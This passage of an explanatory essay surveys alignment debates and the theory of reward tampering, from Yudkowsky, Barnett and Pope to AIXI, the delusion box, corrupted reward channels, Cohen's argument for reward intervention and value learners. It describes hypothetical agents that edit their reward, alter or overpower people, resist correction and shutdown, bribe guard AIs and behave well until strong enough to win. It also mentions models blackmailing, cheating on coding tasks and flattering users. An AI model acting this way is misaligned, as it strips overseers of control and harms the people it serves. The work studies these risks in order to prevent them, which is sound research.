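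In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that the trained systems people build occupy a tiny part of the space of possible minds. He cites work in which researchers joined parts of networks from separate training runs and the result still functioned. He also cites a study in which researchers trained an image classifier by adjusting only 40 numbers in a network of nearly 30 million. Developers also train most of the powerful models on much the same human text. Pope infers that such models will be more like one another, and more like people, than the number of possible minds suggests.

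The two experiments support only the first half of that conclusion. Networks that resemble one another could all share a bias that people lack. Their likeness to people has to come from the data, and it should be strongest where people have written most. Pope similarly argues that developers can most easily instil the behaviour that their data demonstrate most often. By that standard, kindness is easier to instil than an arbitrary goal. But the likeness should be weaker in situations that nobody has written about from experience, such as governing a galaxy.

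Pope also denies that Yudkowsky's smiley-face story refuted Hibbard's 2001 scheme, though he doubts that the scheme would work. The refutation assumes that a trained agent will seek whatever maximises the output of its reward function, and Pope thinks that realistic agents do not. This is the basis of the view that trained agents need not want reward. In his opinion, the story follows from contestable beliefs about how learning shapes a mind, so it can't serve as evidence for them.

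A later result has weakened one of Yudkowsky's comparisons. In 2008 he mocked the hope of making a chess program by showing a neural network sequences of winning and losing moves. As Pope recounts, DeepMind later trained AlphaGo Zero to play Go at a very high level using only the results of its games as reward. The comparison is still useful because a short program can correctly decide who has won any game of Go, including one unlike any played before, while nobody has such a program for happiness.

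### Understanding values, identifying them and caring about them

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that language models should make Yudkowsky and his colleagues more optimistic. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the later name of the Singularity Institute. Barnett separated three achievements that people often run together:

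- *Understanding*: the system has an accurate picture of what people value somewhere inside it. It might still lie about this or stay silent.
- *Identification*: people have a function they can use, which takes an outcome and returns how good it is.
- *Caring*: the system acts to bring about the outcomes that the function rates highly.

Barnett granted that MIRI had never doubted the first and had always thought the third hard. He argued that MIRI had also thought the second hard, and that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had come close to achieving it. He said that anyone could describe an outcome to GPT-4 and get a sensible verdict, "with fidelity approaching an average human". He supported this by appealing to his readers' experience of the model and gave no measurement. He expected later models that also handled images to serve as an adequate human value function, and offered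 to bet against anyone who disagreed.

Barnett's evidence about MIRI's earlier views came from its stories and papers. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, someone asks a genie to get their mother out of a building, and the genie throws her out instead of carrying her to safety. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, warned in *The Value Learning Problem* that a superintelligent machine "will act as programmed", and that the program might fit human intentions poorly. About a year later, Barnett restated his point without the dispute over who had said what. He argued that people who worried about AI around 2015 often imagined a system that followed a flawed goal to its literal extreme, whereas language models usually do what their users mean.

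In the discussion below Barnett's post, Yudkowsky replied that at no time since 1996 had he thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He thought the hard part was getting it to prefer those same things. Human values are complex, so in his view there is a lot to instill and any part of it can go wrong, and better prediction does not make this easier.

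Each side can find support in the older texts. In 2006 Yudkowsky told Hibbard that a superintelligence could certainly tell a smiley from a human smile, which fits his later account. But *Magical Categories* describes the real problem as communicating the boundaries of concepts like "good", which no training data can fully mark out. This is a problem of identification, and language models have made it look less daunting. According to a reviewer of Barnett's post, people in this debate in 2007 expected that only a superintelligence could extract human values into a usable form, and that by then it would be too late to use them. The reviewer said language models had roughly done this while still too weak to be dangerous.

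The remaining disagreement is about whether an agent can be taught to care about people as well as to understand them. Rob Bensinger of MIRI argued that reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against wrong preferences. An agent that reasons poorly about human psychology will probably also make mistakes in economics and biochemistry, so training for general competence will tend to fix its reasoning. But an agent indifferent to human welfare can be just as good at all three subjects, so training for competence does not push it towards caring.

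Another participant, 1a3orn, answered that training corrects whatever the trainers choose to penalise. On this view, if half the examples reward doing the right thing, training corrects wrong preferences as reliably as false beliefs, and the corrections become more detailed as the model improves. This fairly describes training on conduct that people can judge. Bensinger replied with the example of an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi but is supposed to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe. If the agent believes that making diamonds is currently the best way to get its digits, it makes them as well as an agent that wanted diamonds would. Training then has nothing to correct, because the examples fit both goals, just as the smile data fit two rules.

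It is unclear how anyone could distinguish the two agents by their good behaviour alone. One participant asked what it would mean for GPT-4 to predict human preferences without having them, and what observation could show it. Vojta Kovarik thought that current models do care about people's preferences, in the sense that matters for their present use. He wanted powerful systems to care robustly, which meant caring without also caring about something else, in new situations, and under much stronger optimisation. This framing of the disagreement is more useful because it concerns behaviour under particular conditions, at least some of which researchers can create.

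### The argument in 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes the book's central claim, that a mature AI's preferences will be complicated, practically impossible to predict and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". The book compares training to evolution, which selected people for having descendants but left them with a taste for ice cream. In its online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares say a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because developers trained it until it sounded friendly. They argue that many goals could make an AI enjoy playing a friendly role, and that most of these would end badly if the AI pursued them hard.

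That last step applies the counting argument to goals instead of ways of sorting pictures, and it has the same gap. We can't tell which goal training produces by counting the goals that fit friendly behaviour. Barnett and colleagues make this objection with the example of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. Many motives fit the act, including a plan to poison everyone, yet nobody suspects poison without specific evidence. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because people know much more about why coworkers bake than about how trained networks come to act as they do.

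Barnett and colleagues therefore need a positive reason to expect good motives, and they look for one in how training works. Evolution could adjust only the genome, which contains none of what a person learns in life, whereas training adjusts every connection in a network directly, as learning does in a brain. They point out that a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably grow up to condemn it too. Pope had made much the same argument against the comparison with evolution. The argument is a good reason to distrust the ice cream story as a forecast, but it does not settle how a network's motives will extend to situations its training never covered. People raised in the same culture also sometimes develop values their parents did not expect.

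The two sides also interpret the misbehaviour of existing models differently. Yudkowsky and Soares see signs of alien drives in Claude Opus 4's blackmail in tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cheating on coding tasks, and ChatGPT's flattery. Barnett and colleagues, who run the AI company Mechanize and so have a stake in the answer, reply that such behaviour is rare and recognisably human. A reader of their essay noted that this might not matter much for safety, because people's preferences differ too, and a single human who became superintelligent could be a disaster without being alien.

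### Judges that an agent is trying to satisfy

Even if GPT-4 or a successor judges outcomes as well as an average person, its verdicts may still be unsafe to use as the reward for a superintelligent agent. Judging ordinary cases is different from judging cases that an agent has selected for their high scores. Suppose a model wrongly approves one harmful plan in a million. A person who submits a hundred harmful plans has about one chance in ten thousand of getting any approved. An agent that searches ten billion will find about ten thousand that pass. If the agent maximises its score, it will choose one of these whenever it scores higher than every plan the model correctly approves. Researchers have already measured this kind of over-optimisation in reward models.

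This makes the smiley-face example more plausible. The smiley faces could come from a learner that is right about nearly everything, combined with an agent that looks for the exceptions, rather than from a learner that gets human smiles badly wrong. The agent may know that people would object, but that knowledge protects them only if the agent cares about what the judge was supposed to measure.

Pope thinks this sets too high a standard. Every human being, however moral, would act badly under some combination of pain, hunger and exhaustion, and people do not call all humans misaligned for that reason. He argues that a system should be judged by whether it steers towards the inputs that break its values or away from them. His example is ChatGPT, which does not try to trick itself into breaking its rules, though some users try hard to do so. This reply is sound for an agent that has good values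 and wants to keep them, but it gives little reassurance about a separate judge whose score the agent is trying to raise, as in Hibbard's division between a part that recognises happiness and a part that acts.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay replying to Yudkowsky and Soares, takes a position between these. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would make when someone alters a picture to fool them, but they may be reliable enough for practical use, even on pictures unlike their training data. An AI with somewhat inhuman motives might be safe in the same way. But the essay calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such an AI to turn down chances to take power over people once it is smarter than they are, and recommends moving to some other arrangement as fast as possible.

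## The objection that a capable agent will take control of its reward

Even if the office-cleaning robot's program judges every room correctly, which avoids the smiley-face problem, the robot may get more reward by editing the program than by cleaning. Suppose each hour's reward is the program's count of clean rooms divided by ten, so that it lies between 0 and 1. A robot that cleans keeps eight of the ten rooms clean on average and gets 0.8 an hour. A robot that spends an hour breaking into the computer to edit the program gets nothing for that hour, but then gets 1 every hour, whatever state the rooms are in.

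A steady reward of r an hour has a discounted return of r/(1 − γ), so the return from cleaning is 0.8/(1 − γ). Editing gives a reward of 1 an hour, but only after the first hour, so its return is γ/(1 − γ).

| Discount factor γ | Return from cleaning | Return from editing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 80 | 99 |

Editing the program earns the robot more discounted reward whenever the discount factor, γ, exceeds 0.8. Hibbard wanted a discount factor close to 1 so that a machine would not give people drugs that please them today and harm them later. But a high discount factor also makes this robot more willing to give up an hour's reward for control of the program.

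The answer can change if the break-in is slow or risky. If it takes k hours, it is worthwhile only when γᵏ exceeds 0.8, which allows 2 hours of work at γ = 0.9 and 22 hours at γ = 0.99. If there is a probability p that somebody catches the robot and switches it off for good, the one-hour break-in is worthwhile only when (1 − p)γ exceeds 0.8, so a risk above one in five deters the robot at any discount factor. A more capable robot would need less time and run less risk. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that an agent able to take control of the computer it runs on can tamper with its reward. Capability also increases the reward for honest work, since a robot that kept all ten rooms clean would already earn 1 an hour, but even that robot would have a reason to stop anyone from lowering its score.

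After the edit, the robot gains nothing by cleaning. Amodei and colleagues observe that an agent that has found an easy way to get high reward will not be inclined to stop. Ordinary training cannot correct the robot, because training uses low rewards to discourage bad behaviour and the edited program no longer gives any.

### An ideal reward maximiser

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter gave the theory its standard agent, AIXI, in his 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. AIXI maximises reward by definition. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, sets out the formula. If h is the history of everything the agent has done and observed, AIXI takes the action a with the highest value V(ha), where:

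V(ha) = Σₒ ξ(o | ha) · V(hao)

V(h) = w · r + maxₐ V(ha)

The value of an action is the average value of the histories that could result from it, one for each possible observation o, weighted by the probability ξ that AIXI gives to that observation. The value of a history is the reward r in its latest observation, multiplied by a weight w that depends on how far in the future the reward is, plus the value of the best next action. AIXI therefore considers every possible future and assumes it will choose the best action at each later step.

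The probabilities come from computer programs. AIXI treats every program that would have produced its past observations as a possible description of the world, and gives a program n bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. A program ten bits longer than another therefore gets 1/1,024 of the shorter one's weight. Hutter showed that AIXI maximises the expected value of its future, although no computer could carry out the calculation. AIXI models what a reward-seeking agent would do if nothing limited its intelligence.

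AIXI's formula contains a reward but no task. The people who give the reward are part of AIXI's environment, so its actions can affect them. According to Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (2015), Hutter discussed this in his 2005 book and thought that AIXI, or any advanced AI that people reward, might increase its reward by manipulating or threatening them. The designers want the agent to earn reward by improving the world in ways people value, but a reward that people give out of fear adds just as much to the total.

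In *Learning What to Value*, Daniel Dewey (2011) turned this into a general objection. He argued that in the real world, reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward. Since people have different goals, what such agents do will often conflict with what people want. A designer who wants clean offices can reward an agent for clean offices, but the agent's goal is still the reward, and it will abandon the offices when something else earns more. A better reward function changes what the agent must do to earn its reward honestly, but the agent can still cheat. Dewey proposed agents that learn what to value from evidence instead of maximising a reward.

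This objection is unusual because the agent in it fully meets the pursuit condition. The agent pursues what the reward measures, so it alters the measure once it can, and the reward then no longer measures what the designers intended.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked which kinds of ideal agent would falsify their own inputs if they could. They imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and the world that changes the agent's inputs according to a program the agent writes. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. It represents any way a real agent could tamper with its inputs, such as a robot's access to the hardware that issues its reward.

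They considered four agents, which differ in what they maximise:

| Agent | What it maximises | What the box offers | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward received | A constant reward of 1 | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, judged by its observations, as soon as possible | The observations that count as success, without the work | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | A stream so regular that it never errs | Yes |
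| Knowledge-seeking | Information that rules out possible worlds | Nothing, since it wrote the output itself | Not consistently |

Let P be the probability the reinforcement-learning agent assigns to having such a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it has a box but leaves it alone. Programming the box to return 1 gives an expected reward of at least P per step. Leaving it alone gives at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would earn the maximum reward of 1 whenever there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). For the cleaning robot, with r̄ = 0.8, this threshold is about 83 per cent. If the box exists, the robot will eventually become at least that confident of it by exploring.

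The term wireheading comes from experiments in 1954 in which rats pressed a bar to send current to the reward centres of their brains, and preferred this to eating. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, considers the delusion box a precise analogy for wireheading. But the comparison with a rat, or with a person on drugs, can mislead because, as Ring and Orseau point out, the reinforcement-learning agent falsifies only its reward, so it still sees the world and can reason as well as before. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their other observations, so they can no longer see the world.

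The knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box because it has no use for an input it already knows. That does not make it safe, because it values information and would have no reason to spare people who stood in the way of an informative experiment. Ring and Orseau support their results with arguments and some proofs, and Hibbard notes in his 2012 paper that the arguments about the box are not complete proofs. The argument about the reinforcement-learning agent, however, is almost as simple as the robot's arithmetic.

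### Making people easier to satisfy

In the 2015 paper, Hibbard distinguishes self-delusion, in which an agent alters the reward signal it receives, from corruption of the reward's source, in which it alters the people who assign the reward. An agent prevented from altering the signal could still raise its reward by altering those people.

Hibbard (2012) applied this objection to his own proposal in a one-page note published that September, *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*. He conceded that a machine rewarded for people's long-term life satisfaction would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He called this a specific case of the problem that Hutter and Dewey had described. The error also affected his 2004 and 2008 papers, and he referred readers to a new design.

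Suppose a restless woman would reach a satisfaction of 7 out of 10 after years of help with her career. The machine could instead bring her to 9 within a week by altering her brain so that she would be content in any job. The recogniser would be correct to classify her as happy, since she would be active, find her work meaningful, and say that she is happy with her life. Hibbard's safeguards would not protect her. He wanted the recogniser to keep relearning as humans change, so it would apply her altered standards. He also relied on people's complaints to correct the machine, but she would no longer have any complaints.

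The admission concedes much of Robin Lee Powell's 2006 objection about pleasure centres. Hibbard's answer at the time appealed to what most people mean by life satisfaction. That definition excludes the crude alteration Powell raised, but a capable machine could look for another alteration that meets it. The note says that the smiley-face argument is now moot, because it attacks a design that the inventor has withdrawn for another reason. The two objections need different remedies, since better recognition would prevent the machine from mistaking a drawing for a person but would not discourage it from changing the person.

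### Learning from a reward that may be wrong

An agent might be built to doubt its reward. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, worked out how far this could help. They give each state of the world, s, a true reward and an observed reward, with a corruption function C between them:

observed reward in s = Cₛ(true reward in s)

Where nothing is wrong, Cₛ leaves the true reward unchanged. One of the paper's examples is a household robot whose reward sensor shorts out under the shower and reads the maximum. In that state, Cₛ turns every true reward into 1. The same definition covers software bugs, misled supervisors and deliberate hijacking, because it depends only on the true and observed rewards, not on why they differ.

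"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" measures an agent's failure by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew the truth from the start. Its "no free lunch" theorem says that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any agent is at least half that of the worst possible agent. This is because the agent cannot tell from experience which rewards are genuine. A robot that receives a reward of 1 in the shower doesn't know whether that reward is genuine or corrupt, and if it leaves to bake cakes, it has the same problem with the reward for cakes.

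Like Yudkowsky's count of possible concepts, this theorem shows that a learner needs assumptions, but it gives little indication of whether reasonable ones are available. Everitt and colleagues therefore add some: a known set of states is safe from corruption, at most q of the others are corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and high true rewards are common. They prove that, even under these assumptions, an agent that maximises observed reward can fail almost completely, and so can one that treats observed reward only as evidence and maximises the true reward it infers. In the worst cases, both have an average regret of 1 − 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of states and 1 is the largest regret possible. With 25 states, that is 0.96.

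The second agent's failure is more surprising, since its goal is to maximize true reward. But it learns about each state only by visiting it, so its only evidence of a corrupt state's value is the reward that state reports. The agent comes to treat a certain observed reward as the best sign of true reward, and if a corrupt state reports that number, the agent stays there. Designers therefore cannot rely on an agent's goal of maximizing true reward unless the agent can also check the signal.

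Richer feedback can let an agent identify the true rewards even when some of the feedback may be corrupt. Suppose there are two states, at most one of which is corrupt, and in each state the agent gets a report on the value of both. Both reports list the first state's value as 0 and the second's as 1. The agent can be sure these values are true, because both states would have to be corrupt for both reports to be wrong. An ordinary reinforcement learner sees only the 0 while in the first state and the 1 while in the second. Since either value could be corrupt, it can't rule out that both states are worth 0, or that both are worth 1.

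Everitt and colleagues generalise this. If the agent can learn about each state either from a safe state or from more than 2q different states, it can identify the true reward from the safe report or by majority vote, and the average regret of the agent that infers true reward falls to zero over time. Such reports could come from careful human evaluations that the agent receives in the laboratory, or from stories, which can describe almost any situation from anywhere. Watching what people do is less reliable, because the agent learns mainly about states close to the one it is in.

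This result is encouraging for an agent that might encounter a faulty sensor by accident. It is weaker against an agent that can create corruption, because the vote works only while corrupt states are few. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that learns from stories and finds a state in which it hears only stories about its own greatness. A superintelligent agent might be able to corrupt many sources at once. The theorem also covers only errors that depend on where the agent is, so it does not cover a prejudice shared by all the agent's human evaluators.

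When richer feedback is unavailable, less extreme optimisation can help. A quantilising agent tries every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. If few of those states are corrupt, it will probably choose a good one. Under the same assumptions about the environment, and with a suitable threshold, its average regret is at most 1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))². If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the bound is about 0.06, whereas the two maximising agents can have regret close to 1.

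Everitt and colleagues tried this in a grid of 25 tiles. Some goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. They ran each agent 100 times, for a million steps each time. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state, averaged 0.92 in observed reward and 0.009 in true reward, because it spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. A quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.8 averaged about the same observed reward and 0.77 in true reward. Its results varied widely from run to run, as expected of an agent that picks a tile at random and never leaves.

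The experiment shows that an ordinary learner that happens to find a corrupt reward will settle on it without any plan to deceive. In the grid, the agent can try the corrupt tile and then leave it, but an agent that tried disabling its supervisors might not be able to undo the result.

### An experiment with a piece of paper

Hutter returned to the subject in 2022 with Michael Cohen and Michael Osborne in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*. Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford, explained the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. He began by assuming that the goodness of the world could be measured perfectly. In his example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that is always exactly how good the world is compared with how good it could be. A camera films the box, a program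 reads the number from the picture, and an agent receives it as reward.

At least two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. On the distal hypothesis, reward equals the number on the box. On the proximal hypothesis, reward equals the number that the camera sees. The two numbers have always been the same, so past data cannot separate them. An agent that believed the distal hypothesis would try to improve the world. An agent that believed the proximal one would try to control what the camera sees. The argument from there to catastrophe has six premises:

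1. An advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it will look for information that is worth more than it costs.
3. It does not begin with an overwhelming bias towards the distal hypothesis.
4. It can test the hypotheses cheaply.
5. With a rich enough choice of actions, an agent could gain lasting control of its reward.
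6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less able opponent wherever winning is possible.

For the test, the agent only has to put a piece of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, because the signal comes from the camera. The experiment therefore shows the agent that the rule its designers intended is false. In Yudkowsky's smiley-face story, by contrast, the training examples are consistent with the intended rule, and a learner with a suitable bias might pick it.

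A patient agent will investigate possibilities that it considers quite unlikely. Suppose the cleaning robot receives a reward of 0.8 an hour and must give up one hour's reward to test the proximal hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the robot will receive 1 an hour afterwards, and otherwise it will go back to 0.8. With a discount factor of γ, the test increases the robot's expected reward when its probability for the hypothesis exceeds 0.8(1 − γ)/(0.2γ). That threshold is 44 per cent at γ = 0.9, 4 per cent at γ = 0.99 and 0.4 per cent at γ = 0.999.

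One of the interviewers asked whether the designers could hold up pieces of paper during training and tell the agent that those numbers do not count. Cohen replied that they would need some way to tell it, such as a button that marks a reward as void. The agent could then believe that reward equals whatever number the camera records while nobody is pressing the button. This amended hypothesis still fits all the data, and an agent that believed it would still have a reason to tamper. However, it is slightly more complicated than the original. Cohen was interested in whether repeated amendments could make the proximal hypothesis so complicated that an agent would never consider it.

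If the agent accepts the proximal hypothesis and can control its reward, people become an obstacle because they would want to remove the sheet of paper or switch off the machine. The agent therefore does best by making sure they never can. According to the University of Oxford's summary of the study, the agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy and leave them none for growing food.

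### Would an agent with a full score be harmless?

One might expect an agent that controls its reward to lose interest in the world. It would then be useless but not dangerous, and its designers could switch it off and try again. One of Cohen's interviewers suggested something similar, reasoning that an agent clever enough to take over the world should find it easier to hack its own code and give itself the maximum reward.

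Cohen answered that an agent that has taken the easier step still has reason to take the harder one. Even if it maximised its score today, it would expect people to shut it down tomorrow, and it would then lose all later rewards. Suppose the cleaning robot has edited its program and now receives a reward of 1 an hour, with a discount factor of 0.99. If its control is secure, its expected return is 100. If there is a 1 per cent chance each hour that somebody will switch it off for good, that falls to about 50. Removing the risk would roughly double its expected return, a larger gain than it got from editing the program.

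Ring and Orseau had reached a similar result by allowing the world to alter the agent's code. In the case they analyse, the agent can stay as it is or become a simpleton that always takes the same action and gets no reward. Once the agent has programmed the delusion box to return a reward of 1, it earns full reward for exactly as long as its code survives, so it behaves just like an agent whose only goal is survival. It can still foresee threats because it has falsified only its reward.

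Cohen does not think such an agent would ever decide that it was safe enough. His example is a system for deflecting comets. People see using energy as a drawback, but an agent that cares only about reward will use any amount to raise its chance of keeping its reward at the maximum from 99.9999 to 99.99999 per cent. Its reward is already at the maximum, so it has no other use for the energy.

If the agent has a long horizon, this answer refutes the idea that tampering ends its interest in the world. It is less conclusive about what the agent would do to people. Cohen says that an agent nearly certain of its reward would avoid unprecedented acts, such as taking its own computer apart, in case something went wrong. A war with humanity is also unprecedented and could go wrong. Ring and Orseau mention hiding and negotiating, as well as eliminating threats, as ways a goal-seeking agent might make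 itself safe enough to use the box. An agent might prefer to let people keep their farms in exchange for their leaving its reward alone. The case for conflict therefore depends on the sixth premise and on the agent being so much stronger than people that fighting them would be safer than trusting them.

### The premises in dispute

Cohen accepts that several of the premises can fail. An agent that has only ever played chess would probably believe that reward comes from winning. The alternative hypothesis, that a computer on some planet is simulating chess and calculating its reward, is far more complicated, and the agent would have no obvious way to test it through its chess moves. An agent whose work already requires it to understand computers and cameras lacks that protection. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards might find that any experiment would sacrifice too much reward.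 Cohen has also designed an agent for which the premise about rational planning fails, but he expects ordinary progress to produce agents that satisfy the premise unless designers make a special effort to prevent it.

The premise about lasting control is harder to judge. An interviewer objected that powerful groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed. Cohen thought an agent too weak to succeed would have good reason not to try, since people would shut it down for any tampering they noticed. This makes the argument difficult to test, because if it is right, a well-informed agent behaves well until it is strong enough to win, and good behaviour by weaker agents does not count against it.

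Cohen also does not think that people could use other advanced systems as guards. If the guards also maximise long-term reward, a stronger agent could offer them all full reward for their silence, and they would have no reason to refuse. When an interviewer proposed a guard whose reward depends on thwarting the other agent, Cohen called the arrangement unstable because the first mistake by either side could give the other a lasting advantage. His objection does not apply to guards with a goal other than reward.

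The most contested premise is that the agent will look for the source of its reward to get more of it. AIXI, Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent and the robot in the opening calculation all maximise expected reward by definition, and the conclusions about them follow from that. Those conclusions do not establish that an agent trained with rewards will be a reward maximiser, and some researchers argue that it need not be.

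Cohen gives a reason to think that a very capable agent would try to take control of its reward. Suppose an agent plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use its first attempts at each game to find out what raises the score, and then do that. It must treat some observation as information about its goal, and it could interfere with that observation. Cohen doubts that an agent could collect reward far better than any person without trying to interfere.

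The example makes it likely that a general agent will be good at working out what earns a score and will pursue scores when its task calls for it, but it does not show that the agent would put a score above everything else. A person can quickly work out how an unfamiliar game is scored and play hard for points without wanting to break open the console and change the total.

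## Proposals to change what the agent maximises

The office robot edits its program because it maximises whatever reward number it receives. Several researchers have proposed agents that still learn from people but maximise something else, such as how good the state of the rooms is or how well the wishes of the staff who work in them are met. These agents treat people's feedback as evidence about what is valuable.

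One small change is to have the robot score every future it imagines with its current program, even if a different program would be running by then. In this example, an office that nobody cleans gets dirty within the hour, so the current program gives a future of editing and idleness a count of 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the robot used to compare 8 for cleaning with 9 for editing. It now compares 8 with 0, and no discount factor reverses the result.

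### Why an agent would protect its utility function

A utility function is a rule that ranks outcomes or histories by how much the agent wants them, and it need not depend on a reward signal. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently powerful agent will try to preserve its utility function. The agent can only judge a proposed change by its present function, and a future in which it pursues something else usually scores badly. In Omohundro's example, an arsonist suggests that an agent that loves books should burn them, which the agent would consider a terrible change.

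Whether such an agent tampers with its score depends on what its utility function measures. Omohundro's example is a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If its utility is the number in the register, it will raise that number, but if its utility is the number of games it wins in the world, raising the register gains it nothing.

Jürgen Schmidhuber reached the same idea while designing programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. Everitt and colleagues think he may have been the first to encounter the problem of an agent that tampers with its own reward function. In 2007 he proposed that the agent evaluate simulated futures with its present reward function. Everitt and colleagues call an agent that does this a current-reward-function agent, and the repaired robot is an example.

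Omohundro listed three exceptions, in which an agent might change its utility function: when the function refers to its own stored value, when it takes up too much memory, and when the agent can deter attackers by adding a threat to take revenge even at a loss to itself. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds bargains in which a poor agent might accept payment for promoting a marketer's products, or a defeated one might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction. The agent still decides whether to accept these bargains based on the goals it has at the time.

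For the same reason, an agent has a motive to resist correction. If the chess robot's owners try to make it play checkers as well, it will resist, because it would then play less chess. A cleaning robot that protects its program from corruption may also stop its designers from changing the program when they notice that the robot throws away lost phones.

Everitt and colleagues show that this resistance is avoidable. In their example, an agent in a small grid should push diamonds into a goal area, but its first reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change the function's settings itself.

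- An ordinary reinforcement learner changes the settings so that both objects earn reward, and collects both.
- A current-reward-function agent that foresees how a correction would change its later actions avoids the user and collects rocks.
- A current-reward-function agent that ignores this effect plans as if its present function would govern all its later actions too. It has no reason to avoid the user, so the user corrects it and it collects diamonds.

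Omohundro's argument therefore applies to agents that take their own future changes of goal into account, and designers may be able to build agents that don't. The third agent, however, will not protect its reward function from accidents either. Everitt and colleagues also had to assume that the function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read the function, for instance, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

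### Value learners

A current-reward-function agent is only as good as the function it has. Dewey's alternative to a reward maximiser, the value learner, starts out unsure which utility function is right. Its designers supply a set of candidates and a rule for how evidence changes the probability of each. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, sets out the value of an action a for an agent of this kind, which amounts to:

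V(a) = Σₕ P(h | e, a) · Σᵤ P(u | h) · u(h)

Here e is the evidence so far and h is a possible course of events. The inner sum averages h's scores under the candidates u, weighting each candidate by how probable it would be if h had happened.

The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* explains why these weights must come from the future. A drone has to bring a customer a sandwich but does not know whether she is at home or at work. Suppose delivering to the right place adds 1 to its utility and finding out where she is subtracts 0.1. If the drone guesses, its expected utility is 0.5. If it finds out first, it will know which utility function is right and will satisfy it, so its expected utility is 0.9. A drone that scored this plan by its present half-and-half utility function would give it only 0.4, so it would never try to find out.

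But weights that depend on future evidence also give the agent a reason to choose its evidence. Armstrong's example is an agent that thinks it equally likely that cakes are good and that deaths are good. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask its programmer which is right, and it has worked out that the answer will be cake. If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it will stay undecided, cause three deaths and score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it avoids asking. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause one death, it would be very keen to hear the programmer say "cake".

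Armstrong proposes a condition called conservation of expected ethics, under which no action may change the average probability that the agent expects to give a candidate later. If the agent knows it will be told "cake", it must already believe that cake is the right answer. It can still learn, because an agent that thinks both answers equally likely can ask and become certain. Armstrong shows that the condition must also hold given any particular fact. Suppose the agent does not know which option is easier, and somebody is about to tell it that the moral option is the hard one. Hearing this would leave the probability of each candidate at one half but lower the agent's expected score from 1.5 to 1, so the agent would prefer not to be told.

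Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, built a similar condition into an agent that learns its utility function from rewards. They illustrate the danger with a chess player that is two-thirds sure that losing is worth −1 and one-third sure that it is worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 either way. If the agent leaves its reward sensor alone, losing has an expected value of −1/3, so it prefers the neutral position. But it could lose on purpose and set the sensor to always read 1. Only the second view predicts a reward of 1 after a loss, so the agent would become certain that losing is worth +1, and it therefore gives this plan a value of 1.

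Everitt and Hutter restrict the agent to actions after which it expects the rewards that its present beliefs about value would predict. Under those beliefs, a reward of 1 after a loss has a one-third chance, but altering the sensor would make it certain, so the rule excludes altering the sensor. They proved that an agent under this rule gains nothing by falsifying its evidence. They also tested the rule in a toy world of 20 states, where an ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state with a falsified reward. Under most settings, the constrained agent allowed itself only states with unfalsified rewards. These results cover only a single action followed by a single reward, and the designers must identify a few states where they know the reward is not falsified.

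*Value learners & wireheading* raises the more practical worry that real agents can only approximate the formula. An agent that looks a fixed number of steps ahead knows that tomorrow it will care about a day that it doesn't care about today. It will want to alter itself to prevent this, much as a hedonist who cares only about the next three years might want to stop a later self from worrying about a loan due in the fourth.

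### Judging the world through a model of it

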